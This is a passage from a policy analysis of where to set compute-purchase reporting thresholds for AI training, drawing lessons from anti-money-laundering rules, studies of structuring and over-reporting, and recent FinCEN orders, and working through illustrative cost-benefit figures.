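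The share of reports that would reveal the development of harmful models depends on whether developing them takes as much compute as the leading AI companies use. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that a small number of advanced chips would give a Chinese organisation little that it could not already get at home, while very heavy use suggests that a customer is developing a frontier model. They still wanted Commerce to collect totals for each region every six months to notice a surge in smaller rentals.

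Their argument is persuasive for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI, but weaker for a military project with a narrow purpose. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* cites a CNBC report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800s. CNBC also linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of US bases. It is unclear when the company got the chips, so the purchase may have been legal.

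The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips. Sixteen of them running for a year at 40% of top speed would perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 to use restricted chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, that would buy even less compute, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

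A developer can also fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular task. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. If most harmful projects rely on fine-tuning, they will be scattered among the many smaller purchases, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will miss nearly all of them.

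## How do buyers and providers change their behaviour under a threshold?

A base rate measured before a reporting rule takes effect may not last, because the rule can change how people behave. Some customers will split their purchases or buy elsewhere. Providers may report almost every customer if they fear a fine, or as little as they can if they fear losing a big customer.

### Staying under $10,000

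By the mid-1980s, American criminals were splitting large sums of cash into smaller deposits to avoid currency reports. Congress banned the practice, called structuring or smurfing, in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2023).

Under FinCEN's definition, anyone who arranges cash transactions to avoid a report is structuring, regardless of the amounts or the number of banks or days involved. Suppose a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday. The bank adds up cash only within one business day, so it files no currency report. But if the customer chose those amounts to avoid a report, the deposits are illegal, and FinCEN tells banks in *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* to treat such a pattern as a reason for a suspicion report.

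Economists look for this behaviour by measuring bunching. They fit a smooth curve to the transactions well above and well below a threshold, then use it to estimate how many there would be near the threshold if nobody responded to it. More transactions than estimated just below the threshold and fewer just above it suggest that people have adjusted their transactions.

*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) found bunching among cryptocurrency customers, who adjusted the size of their transactions to avoid screening. An earlier version, *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, examined more than 60 exchanges and a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros.

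Jensen and colleagues studied alert thresholds that a Danish bank keeps secret and found no bunching in about 300,000 transactions. In simulations, their method always detected structuring when criminals had split 0.5% of transactions but often missed it at 0.1%, so it could have missed a small amount of structuring at the bank. The contrast with Nershi's result suggests that publishing a threshold affects behaviour, although the Danish bank may simply have had few launderers. A threshold written into a compute law would be public, but a provider could keep its own alert settings secret unless an employee leaked them.

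### Innocent customers near the line

Bunching shows roughly how many transactions people have adjusted, but not which ones. In an invented example, the smooth curve predicts 200 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000, but a bank records 230, so about 30 are probably structured. A filter that flagged all 230 would have a precision of 13%. The other 200 flags would be false positives, such as a restaurant owner depositing $9,500 after a good weekend.

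Enforcing rules against structuring can harm people whose money is legal. American tax investigators seized money from people suspected of structuring, often without filing a criminal complaint. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration later examined 278 investigations in which it could establish where the money came from. In 252 of them (91%), the owners had obtained it legally, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*. Of those 252 cases, 210 mainly involved businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, according to a passage of the audit quoted in Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*.

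The owners in the 91% may still have broken the law, since structuring is illegal even when, say, a restaurant owner splits honest takings to avoid paperwork. But TIGTA notes that the purpose of the seizures was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard most of them targeted the wrong people. In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing money for structuring alone when the source was legal, except in unusual circumstances.

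A compute threshold would produce similar false positives. MiniMax, for example, could be close to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without trying to avoid it. Other companies might deliberately train a smaller model to avoid reporting, which would be lawful and might be welcome to a government worried about very large models. A company that secretly split one large run into several supposedly separate ones would be evading the rule, but the records could show all three kinds of customer buying just below the threshold. A compute law would therefore need to define structuring by purpose, and officials would need evidence of purpose beyond the size of the purchase.

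### Can providers detect a divided training run?

A developer can split work across accounts, providers or time periods so that no single record exceeds the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could detect this if they pooled their records.

In one proposed scheme, providers first screen for jobs that might be training. A job counts if the customer declares it as training, or if its total operations, its speed or the speed of its network is high enough. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, screening would start at 10^24. The second step is to add up a customer's possible training jobs, including consecutive jobs and simultaneous ones that exchange a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed are too high, the customer faces an inspection.

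Seferis and Fist argue that disguising the work would not help much. A customer can add misleading activity to a job, but cannot remove the operations that the training requires. Their case rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How secure it is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run | Plausible for a whole run, but many more could host part of one |
| Providers can measure operations, speed and data traffic without reading code | They already collect most of this |
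| Providers know who their customers are | The US proposal to require identity checks has apparently not taken effect |
| Providers share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator | Only partly true today, and the main obstacle is political |
| Developers won't spend more than about 18 months on a training run | Typical runs take about 100 days |

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth assumptions. If providers don't verify identities, one customer with two accounts looks like two customers. If they don't share reports, nobody sees the whole of a run split between two providers.

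The time limit matters because a patient developer could use a small number of chips for years. Seferis and Fist would count it as a success if detection forced a run to take three years or more, because the leading models would have advanced by then. Such a delay works against a company trying to compete with OpenAI, but it is less reassuring if the developer wants one particular dangerous capability, which may still be dangerous three years later. Seferis and Fist also cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering both thresholds.

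Seferis and Fist have not tested the scheme on real customers. They say it would fail if someone found a way to train the parts of a leading model with almost no communication between them.

Developers have already moved some way in that direction. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that let groups of chips exchange data up to 500 times less often. The models in the experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss had at most a billion parameters. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. These models performed worse than others of similar size and were still far smaller than the leading ones.

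Kryś and colleagues conclude that dividing a run has become much more feasible, though they don't know how likely anyone is to try it. They expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information, and they warn that providers don't yet cooperate enough. They also consider progress on customer checks and monitoring too slow. Seferis and Fist describe what providers could detect if they did cooperate, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Kryś and colleagues also stress that the new methods don't reduce the total compute a developer has to obtain.

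### The price of linking accounts

Detecting a large run that has been split into several small jobs requires records of the small jobs. Lowering the screening threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP raises the upper bound on the number of reportable purchases a hundredfold, to 150,000 a year, and nearly all the additional records would concern customers who had not split a run.

Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms because only a few companies can afford leading training runs, so the checks should not cost too much. That is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP. But a 10^24 FLOP run costs a hundredth as much, so many universities and start-ups could afford one, and many small providers could supply the chips. The scheme would have to cover them too.

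The speed test would also flag some honest customers. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit set low enough that a run below it would take at least three to four years to reach the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. About 2,700 H100s at 40% of top speed would reach that threshold in three years. The chemistry company's 4,000 H100s exceed that speed, so the scheme would send the company for inspection even though its 90-day rental comes to only about an eighth of the threshold.

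Linking accounts also creates errors that a simple threshold doesn't. If 5,000 customers passed the screening level, they would form about 12.5 million possible pairs. If the matching software wrongly linked one unrelated pair in 100,000, it would create about 125 false links. Many of the linked customers would still fall below the threshold when combined, but some would not. Two start-ups that share an investor, an office building and a reseller might have to prove that they are not training one model together.

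The software could compare coded customer numbers instead of names, as Seferis and Fist suggest, and reveal a name only when a combined total looks suspicious. This would protect the other customers' privacy, but somebody would still have to collect their records.

### How fines can make reports useless

The firms that file reports respond to incentives too. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Takáts models a bank that must decide whether to report a transaction and shows that a large fine can destroy the value of its reports.

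The bank first decides whether to pay for a check, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is suspicious. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

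Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 transactions involve laundering, and that the check correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the legitimate transactions. It flags 1,080 transactions, 90 of which involve laundering. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, 8.3% of its reports concern laundering. The other 10 laundering cases are among the 8,920 transactions the check does not flag.

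Now suppose a report costs $1,000 to file, and the government proves 5% of unreported laundering. A clean-looking transaction has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, so leaving it unreported has about a 1 in 17,840 chance of leading to a fine. If the fine is above $17.8 million, the expected fine exceeds the cost of a report, and the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. The share of reports that involve laundering then falls to 1%, the base rate, so investigators learn nothing from the fact that a transaction was reported.

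A very small fine also fails, because the bank would save money by not checking its customers at all. If each check costs $10, this happens when the fine is below about $260,000. Between the two limits, the bank checks its customers and reports only the suspicious ones. So as fines rise, prosecutions increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts finds that the highest fines are worse for society than none, because banks spend money on reports that carry no information.

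Fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government has more reason to investigate and is more likely to discover a missed case. The same fine therefore puts more pressure on the bank. If the government proved 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $8.9 million. Legislators worried about catastrophic misuse of AI might be inclined to set very large fines for providers, which in this model could make the reports less useful.

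Takáts suggests lower fines, or a period of immunity for banks that report well. The government could also charge a fee for each report and return the money to the industry, so that banks don't pay more overall. The fee would discourage unnecessary reports, as a higher filing cost would. Automation has the opposite effect. If software cut the cost of a report from $1,000 to $10, a fine of about $178,000 would lead the bank in the example to report everything. That is below the maximum civil fine in the January 2024 cloud proposal, which is at least $250,000. A provider could generate compute reports from its billing records very cheaply.

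The model's most questionable assumption is that a report gives investigators no idea how suspicious the transaction was. Real reports include a description, so investigators can rank them to some extent. Over-reporting would then make the useful reports harder to find, but not worthless.

### Do banks cry wolf?

American data from around 2000 fit the theory fairly well. Takáts found that annual suspicion reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report activity that isn't really suspicious.

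There are other explanations for the growth. GAO reported in 2009 that the number of suspicious activity reports banks filed each year had risen from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. The regulators, investigators and banks it interviewed mainly credited public action against a few banks and software that detected more unusual activity than employees could. The first cause fits the theory, but the software would have increased reports even without larger fines.

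Italian studies have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (2022), Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues studied 2009–2012, after Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgement of risk. They conclude that banks probably demanded less evidence before filing, which led to more false reports but fewer missed cases. However, they inferred the standard of evidence from the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so an increase in reports would look like a lower standard even if banks had become better at finding launderers.

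*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data on report quality, because Italy's financial intelligence unit rates each report. It compares banks that regulators inspected in 2012–2013 with similar uninspected banks. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports, and the share that the unit rated as high-risk didn't change significantly. Most of the increase came from banks that regulators had reprimanded or punished after the inspection.

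This is good evidence that more pressure doesn't always make reports worse. It is still compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts useless reports only when the pressure is excessive, since Italian banks may have been below that point.

### Would compute providers behave like banks?

A bank with millions of customers loses little if one leaves, but a compute provider may depend heavily on a few. Tencent's agreement with a Japanese provider, for example, was worth $1.2 billion. The risk of losing such a customer gives the provider another reason not to report.

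Takáts's model can show how much difference this makes. If a $100 million contract earns a provider $20 million in profit, and a report brings a 1% chance that the customer leaves, the report costs the provider $200,000 on average. With the other figures unchanged, it would take a fine of about $48 million to make the provider check such customers and report the suspicious ones. But a fine of $17.8 million would already make it report every small customer, whose reports cost only $1,000 each.

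A single fine for all customers could therefore produce too many reports on small customers and too few on large ones. A fine that rises with the value of the transaction would work better. The January 2024 proposal allowed fines of up to twice that value, or $200 million in this example. That would be enough to make the provider report large customers that seem suspicious, but not all large customers.

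Evidence from banking also suggests that firms may loosen their standards when they badly need customers. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of suspicion reports across American counties and found more in counties whose banks were less profitable or faced more competition. The paper's statistical model suggests that these banks had looser standards, which attracted so many criminals that the number of reports rose anyway. Banks with more reports were also more likely to be caught breaking anti-money-laundering rules later, which would be surprising if most of the extra reports were filed only out of caution.

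A cloud company with half-empty data centres might gain customers by asking few questions. A regulator could not detect this from the number of reports alone, because a high number might come from a cautious provider or from one with many suspicious customers.

These problems mainly affect suspicion reports. When a rule requires a report once a transaction reaches a fixed size, the provider can tell its customer that it had no choice, and an auditor can check the billing records for missing reports. Even so, a provider that wanted to protect a customer just above the threshold could lower its estimate of the compute used by assuming that its chips spent more time idle.

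### Moving out of reach

A customer who dislikes a reporting rule can also rent compute in a country without one, or buy chips and run them privately. Nobody has measured how many would do so, because no government has yet required providers to report large rentals.

Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, partly because it could push them towards foreign providers or China's own technology. If a customer moves to its own hardware, the US government can no longer get usage records from the provider or have the customer's access cut off. A reporting duty is much milder than a ban, so fewer customers should leave, but those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

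If customers who misuse compute left to avoid reporting, the remaining reports would be less informative. Suppose 1,000 customers exceed a threshold and 5 of them misuse their compute. If 4 of those 5 leave, along with 100 honest customers who dislike the paperwork, the share of reports that involve misuse falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%. Officials might conclude that the rule had deterred misuse, even though most of it had moved elsewhere.

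Moving to a private data centre is harder for the largest projects. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, and Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts. Few organisations could quickly build a private site of that size. A project of 10^24 FLOP could fit in a much smaller data centre, so a lower threshold would cover more customers who could realistically move.

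Egan and Heim would address foreign rentals by persuading other governments to adopt similar rules. For private hardware, they suggest that large technology companies could monitor and record their own use, in line with the rules for providers, though this would still rely on self-reporting.

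## Where should a compute threshold be set?

A government should keep lowering a compute threshold only as long as each additional report is worth more than it costs. With the invented figures below, a report is worth requiring when the chance of misuse is higher than about 1 in 2,250. Nobody has measured how common misuse is among smaller purchases, so this rule can't yet be used to set a threshold in FLOP, but it does show which disagreements matter most.

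### When one more report is worth it

Take the purchases just below the current threshold. Let b be the chance that one of them involves misuse, s the sensitivity, B the benefit of catching a case, and C the cost of a report, including the review and any harm to an honest customer. Lowering the threshold to cover these purchases pays off as long as

b × s × B > C.

Sensitivity here means the share of misuse cases that officials recognise once they have looked into the report. If a report costs $20,000, catching a case is worth $50 million and officials recognise 90% of cases, the two sides are equal when

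b = 20,000 / (0.9 × 50,000,000) = 1/2,250.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If officials recognised only 30% of cases because front companies fooled them, b would have to be above 1 in 750. If catching a case prevented $50 billion of harm instead of $50 million, b would only have to be above 1 in 2.25 million. Two people who agree on the facts about the compute market can therefore want very different thresholds if one is thinking of smuggled chips and the other of a catastrophe.

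The decision to lower a threshold should depend on the chance of misuse among the purchases that the change would add, not the average among all reports. The next table uses invented figures and the same sensitivity and benefit.

| Size of purchase | Purchases a year | Cases of misuse | Chance of misuse | Value of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 200 | 4 | 1 in 50 | $900,000 |
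| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 500 | $90,000 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 15,000 | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | $9,000 |

If each report costs $20,000, the threshold should be 10^25. Lowering it to 10^24 would add 15,000 reports, which would cost $300 million and bring only $135 million of benefit. The lower threshold would still look fine on average, since there would be 11 cases in 17,200 purchases, or about 1 in 1,560.

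Officials who follow the rule can also stop too early. If misuse is most common among mid-sized purchases, as it may be for chip smuggling, reports just below a high threshold could fail the test while reports of smaller purchases pass it. Officials would then have to compare whole ranges of purchases instead of stopping at the first failure.

### How many reports can an office review?

Suppose the agency can review only 1,000 purchases a year. With a threshold of 10^24 it would receive 17,200 reports, and if its staff picked 1,000 of them at random, they would catch a case about every other year. A threshold high enough to produce only 1,000 reports would cover the 200 largest purchases and 800 from the middle range. Staff could review them all and would catch about five cases a year. The agency should also try to hire more people, because each extra review in the middle range is worth $90,000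 and costs $20,000.

Using software to pick out the reports that deserve a full review could make the 10^24 threshold worthwhile. If filing a report costs $2,000, a full review costs the other $18,000, and the software flags 3% of honest purchases, the average cost per honest purchase falls to $2,540. If officials also still catch 90% of the misuse, the break-even chance of misuse drops to about 1 in 17,700. Staff would have about 525 reviews to do.

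This is the main way a false-positive rate should affect a threshold. In the illustration, a threshold of 10^24 would still pay for itself at a false-positive rate of 35%, but the office would run out of reviewers at about 6%.

### What a report costs an honest customer

The paperwork can cost far more than the $3.40 that GAO calculated for a currency report. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a rule requiring reports on homes that companies and trusts buy without a loan. *The Federal Government Tried to Spy on Your Financial Transactions* (Wake, 2026) gives the expected cost as over half a billion dollars a year for 800,000 to 850,000 sales, or roughly $600 each. A compute report that had to name a customer's ultimate owners would probably cost closer to $600 than to $3.40.

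Delay could cost much more. If the chemistry company had to wait a week for permission while its 4,000 chips sat idle, it would lose about $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. On the figures above, making a customer wait that long would be worthwhile only if the chance of misuse was at least 1 in 33. The company could avoid most of this loss by applying before its rental began, provided the agency answered on time.

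A report can also expose trade secrets. The January 2024 cloud proposal would have required technical details from which a competitor could estimate the size of a company's next model and when it would be ready. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify such information and how it would be kept secure. They would limit collection to a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and exclude the training data. They still expect companies to resist, although they note that the largest American AI companies had said they were willing to work with the government.

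Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which thought that Biden's 2023 order would contribute to "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". Foreign customers who suspect that this is the motive might take their business elsewhere.

Small providers would find all this harder than Amazon would, because they have fewer customers across whom to spread the cost of lawyers and software. The smallest banks in GAO's sample likewise spent a larger share of their budgets on compliance than the largest did.

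### The $200 threshold at the Mexican border

In March 2025, FinCEN cut the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California. These businesses cash cheques, sell money orders and transfer money for customers who often have no bank account. From April 14, they had to report every cash transaction above the new threshold and collect the customer's name, address and Social Security or taxpayer number. The best account of what followed is in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on a lawsuit by a small shop in San Diego.

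The shop, Novedades, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a currency report. The order covered at least 99% of its transactions. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the reports would add 14 to 17 hours of work a day in a shop that usually has one person on duty. That may be an underestimate, because she also said each report would take about 25 minutes. At that rate, reporting the shop's 2,200 to 2,500 monthly transactions would take around 30 hours a day, unless one report often covered several transactions. Reason (2025) describes another business, Valuta, that filed more than 53 reports a day.

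In the one week that Novedades was subject to the order, it also lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom Escobar explained the new rules. Some feared that officials would put them on a list of criminals. Others said they would go to shops outside the listed ZIP codes, and one such shop was five minutes away by car. A competitor had already called one customer to invite him to switch.

In 1989, the Treasury said it would send such orders privately to the businesses concerned, because criminals who learned of an order would move to another branch. But FinCEN published the 2025 order in the Federal Register, so a launderer could avoid it as easily as Escobar's customers could.

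FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025. By February 23, 2026, 86 businesses had filed 700,000 reports, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Mom-and-pop stores affected by Trump admin's anti-money laundering measure*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. That is about 8,100 reports per business. At the government's estimate of 24 minutes each, the reports took 280,000 hours.

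The benefit to the government is much harder to determine. FinCEN examined more than 100 businesses along the border, using over a million currency reports and 87,000 suspicion reports. By December 22, 2025, this had led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the IRS and more than 50 warning letters, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN, OFAC Intensify Efforts Targeting Mexican Cartel Money Laundering*. Those actions concerned whether the businesses had followed the rules, not whether their customers were laundering money. FinCEN says the order gives investigators leads on drug cartels, but its announcement does not include the number of leads or what became of them.

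### What the courts said

In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that protects covered businesses in the San Diego area from the 2025 order. Two of the three judges thought FinCEN had probably broken the law in several ways. The statute let FinCEN issue orders, but they thought this one looked like a general rule, and an agency must invite public comment before making a rule. They also thought FinCEN had failed to consider the cost of compliance. The government's only evidence to the contrary was a draft memo dated "March XX", and its lawyer could not say what the XX meant. The third judge, Kenneth Lee, dissented because he thought the shop had not proved it would suffer irreparable harm.

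Texas businesses have won narrower injunctions. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents ten of them, a judge in San Antonio protected those ten after finding that the order was probably illegal and violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The appeals court in California did not rule on that point. In September 2026, another appeals court was still considering a Texas case.

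FinCEN's current *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) keeps the $1,000 threshold but no longer covers California or Arizona. It exempts businesses with an injunction and encourages the others to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000.

A court also ruled against FinCEN's rule on home purchases in March 2026. Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes the rule, reports in *A court finally tells FinCEN there is nothing questionable* that the court found FinCEN had not shown that purchases without a loan are suspicious as a category. Large compute purchases aren't suspicious as a category either. An agency would have a stronger legal case for requiring compute reports if it presented them as a register of large projects than if it called the buyers suspects.

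The comparison with compute has limits. Escobar's customers were people cashing a week's pay, whereas customers near 10^26 FLOP are companies spending over $100 million. But a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, or about $140,000 of compute at $2 per chip-hour, would start to affect university laboratories and small firms that have never had to file anything.

### High, low or something other than compute?

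Most of the debate is between people who want a threshold that only the leading developers would cross, people who want a much lower one, and people who would rather not rely on compute.

| Position | Would the provider report the chemistry company's 4,000 chips? | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP | No | Fine-tuning and small specialised models |
| Low threshold, such as 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Private hardware that nobody has registered |
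| Trigger based on the buyer | Only if its owners or funding raised concern | Customers with a clean name |
| Trigger based on the model's abilities | No, but the developer might have to report after testing | Dangers that the tests do not cover |

The argument for a high threshold is that it would affect very few people. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that training compute roughly tracks what a model can do, and that developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. Because the most advanced models cost millions of dollars to train, a threshold can cover them without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. Like Heim and Koessler, they treat it only as a first filter.

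Critics can reply that the government already knows who the largest developers are, so a report from OpenAI's provider would add little to what OpenAI could tell it. A high threshold would also miss somebody who fine-tunes an existing model for a harmful purpose. California's legislature tried to deal with this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill set a separate, lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million for fine-tuning a model that it already covered. Even that many operations is about 500 times what Chang Guang's 16 chips could have performed in a year.

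Supporters of an international halt start from a much larger estimate of the harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. The paper notes that proposals often mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling. Officials would not have to judge a customer's intentions, because any training run above the limit would be a violation, even one meant to cure cancer. A good training detector would therefore catch exactly what the law prohibits.

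Enforcing a ceiling requires reports on purchases well below it, though, because customers can split their purchases. Seferis and Fist would start screening at a hundredth of the ceiling. For a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, that means 10^23 FLOP, and the world's chips could supply up to 1.5 million purchases of that size a year. At $20,000 each, reports on all of them would cost $30 billion. Assuming a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and officials would recognise 90% of dangerous projects, the reports would be worth the cost if there was at least a 1 in 30 chance of such a project each year. Somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 should therefore oppose the low threshold unless reports become much cheaper.

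A country that adopted a low ceiling alone would also lose customers to its neighbours, as Novedades did. This is one reason Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global agreement, though they acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology do not exist yet.

The third position has good evidence behind it. Transaction size only weakly predicted which cash reports investigators opened, and the known chip-smuggling cases depended on who the buyer was. Several worrying projects used very little compute. Pistillo and colleagues concede that training compute does not track every risk and does not precisely measure how harmful a model may be.

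The alternatives to a compute threshold also have weaknesses. A smuggler can get past checks on customers by quickly setting up a respectable-looking company. A test based on the size of the firm, like the $500 million revenue conditions in California and New York, would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales. Testing a model's abilities gets closest to measuring the danger, but a cloud provider can't do this when it signs a contract because the model doesn't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that these tests can't find problems nobody has thought of.

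For a compute provider, the most practical reporting trigger is probably the size of the purchase combined with facts about the buyer. Tests of the model's abilities are better suited to requirements for developers.

### Tiers

A law could set more than one threshold, requiring providers to keep records of fairly small purchases, report larger ones and obtain approval for the largest. American banks must already keep records of smaller transactions and report larger ones.

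Each duty has a different cost and therefore a different break-even point under the decision rule. The figures below are again invented, with a sensitivity of 90% and a benefit of $50 million.

| Duty | Cost per honest purchase | Chance of misuse at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record | $500 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Send a report | $20,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
| Wait a week for approval | $1.36 million | 1 in 33 |

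Using the same benefit for records, reports and approval overstates the value of records and understates the value of approval. A record helps only if an investigator later asks for it, and by then the harm may have happened. If that reduced a record's benefit from $50 million to $5 million, its break-even chance would be 1 in 9,000, still lower than for a report. Approval can stop a training run before it starts, so it may be worth much more than a report that officials read afterwards.

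Tiers would also limit the privacy problem. Reports under the Bank Secrecy Act go into a database that 464 agencies can search, according to FinCEN. A record that stays with the provider is available only to an investigator with a reason to request it. However, Seferis and Fist would detect a divided training run by searching for patterns across providers, which nobody can do with records that stay with each provider.

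### A threshold that depends on the buyer

A recent FinCEN order in Minnesota varies the reporting duty with the customer's risk. Mondaq's *FinCen Renews Its Focus On Minnesota* explains that banks and money transmitters in two counties must report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more, to combat benefits fraud. Banks don't have to report transfers by customers in sixteen categories that FinCEN considers lower-risk. The renewed order runs until February 6, 2027.

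An agency might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for customers that have rented from the same provider for years and 10^24 FLOP for new companies whose owners are hard to identify. The November 2026 remote-access rule already treats customers very differently depending on where their parent company is based. If the agency is right about which customers are riskier, it will catch more misuse than a single threshold would with the same number of reports.

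If the threshold varies with a buyer's perceived risk, the risk assessment may be wrong, and the mistake would be hard to notice. Officials who watch one group more closely will find more cases in it, which then seems to justify the extra attention. Smugglers would also have a reason to buy an old company with a good record. And exemptions save work only if they are easy to claim. Banks rarely exempt their customers from currency reports because doing so is too much work.

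### Random audits

Random audits of purchases below the threshold would address part of that problem by showing how common misuse is among customers who look ordinary. The decision rule requires that rate, which nobody knows.

Rare misuse takes many audits to measure. Ruling out a misuse rate above 1% would take 300 clean audits, which would cost $6 million at $20,000 each. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,250 would take about 6,750 clean audits and cost $135 million. An agency could realistically use audits to discover that a threshold is far too high, but hardly to prove that it is low enough.

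Random audits below the threshold would also make it riskier to split purchases. If officials audit 2% of these purchases at random, a customer who divides a large run into 20 purchases has a 33% chance of being audited at least once. The audit would then have to reveal that the purchase was part of a larger run, which might require records from other providers.

Honest customers would bear most of the burden, and a start-up with a clean record could be audited purely by chance. An agency could ease the burden by paying customers for their time. It could also avoid auditing anyone twice within a few years, but customers who had just been audited would then know that they would not be audited again soon.

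### Why a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it. The table starts at 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its level each year, the estimate cited by Seferis and Fist, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's long-term trend suggests.

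| Years from now | Threshold that tracks the same ability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

After two years, the thresholds differ by a factor of 225. The gap would grow more slowly if the largest runs stayed behind the fivefold trend, as the known ones did between mid-2025 and September 2026. Legislators have to decide what the threshold should track before anyone can update it properly. A government worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, should choose the falling threshold unless defences improve as fast as the algorithms do, while the rising threshold is better for keeping a register of the most advanced projects.

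### Ways of updating it

The simplest method is a scheduled review by experts. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel that meets regularly and is guided by broad tests of ability. When a model matched the previous best performance with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the FLOP threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament.

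A requirement to review the threshold helps only if the agency carries out the review. The Treasury never raised its cash reporting threshold towards the inflation-adjusted $72,880 that GAO calculated, and it missed Congress's deadline for reviewing the threshold.

Automatic indexing lowers the threshold without anyone having to act. A law could, for example, cut it by two-thirds every January. But estimates of algorithmic progress are rough. If the compute needed for a given ability only halved each year, after three years the threshold would be less than a third of what it should be.

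A falling threshold would also produce many more reports. If it started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year while total computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold, the maximum number of reportable purchases would rise from about 1,500 a year to 12,000 after one year and 91,000 after two. The agency would have to expand its reviewing capacity just as fast or use an increasingly accurate filter.

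Indexing can also raise a threshold as compute gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have covered new models only if training them took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a run just above 10^26 FLOP would meet both conditions, but below about $1.43 it would fail the cost condition. As prices fell, the cost condition would have protected smaller developers, but it would also have exempted models as large as those that first worried the legislature.

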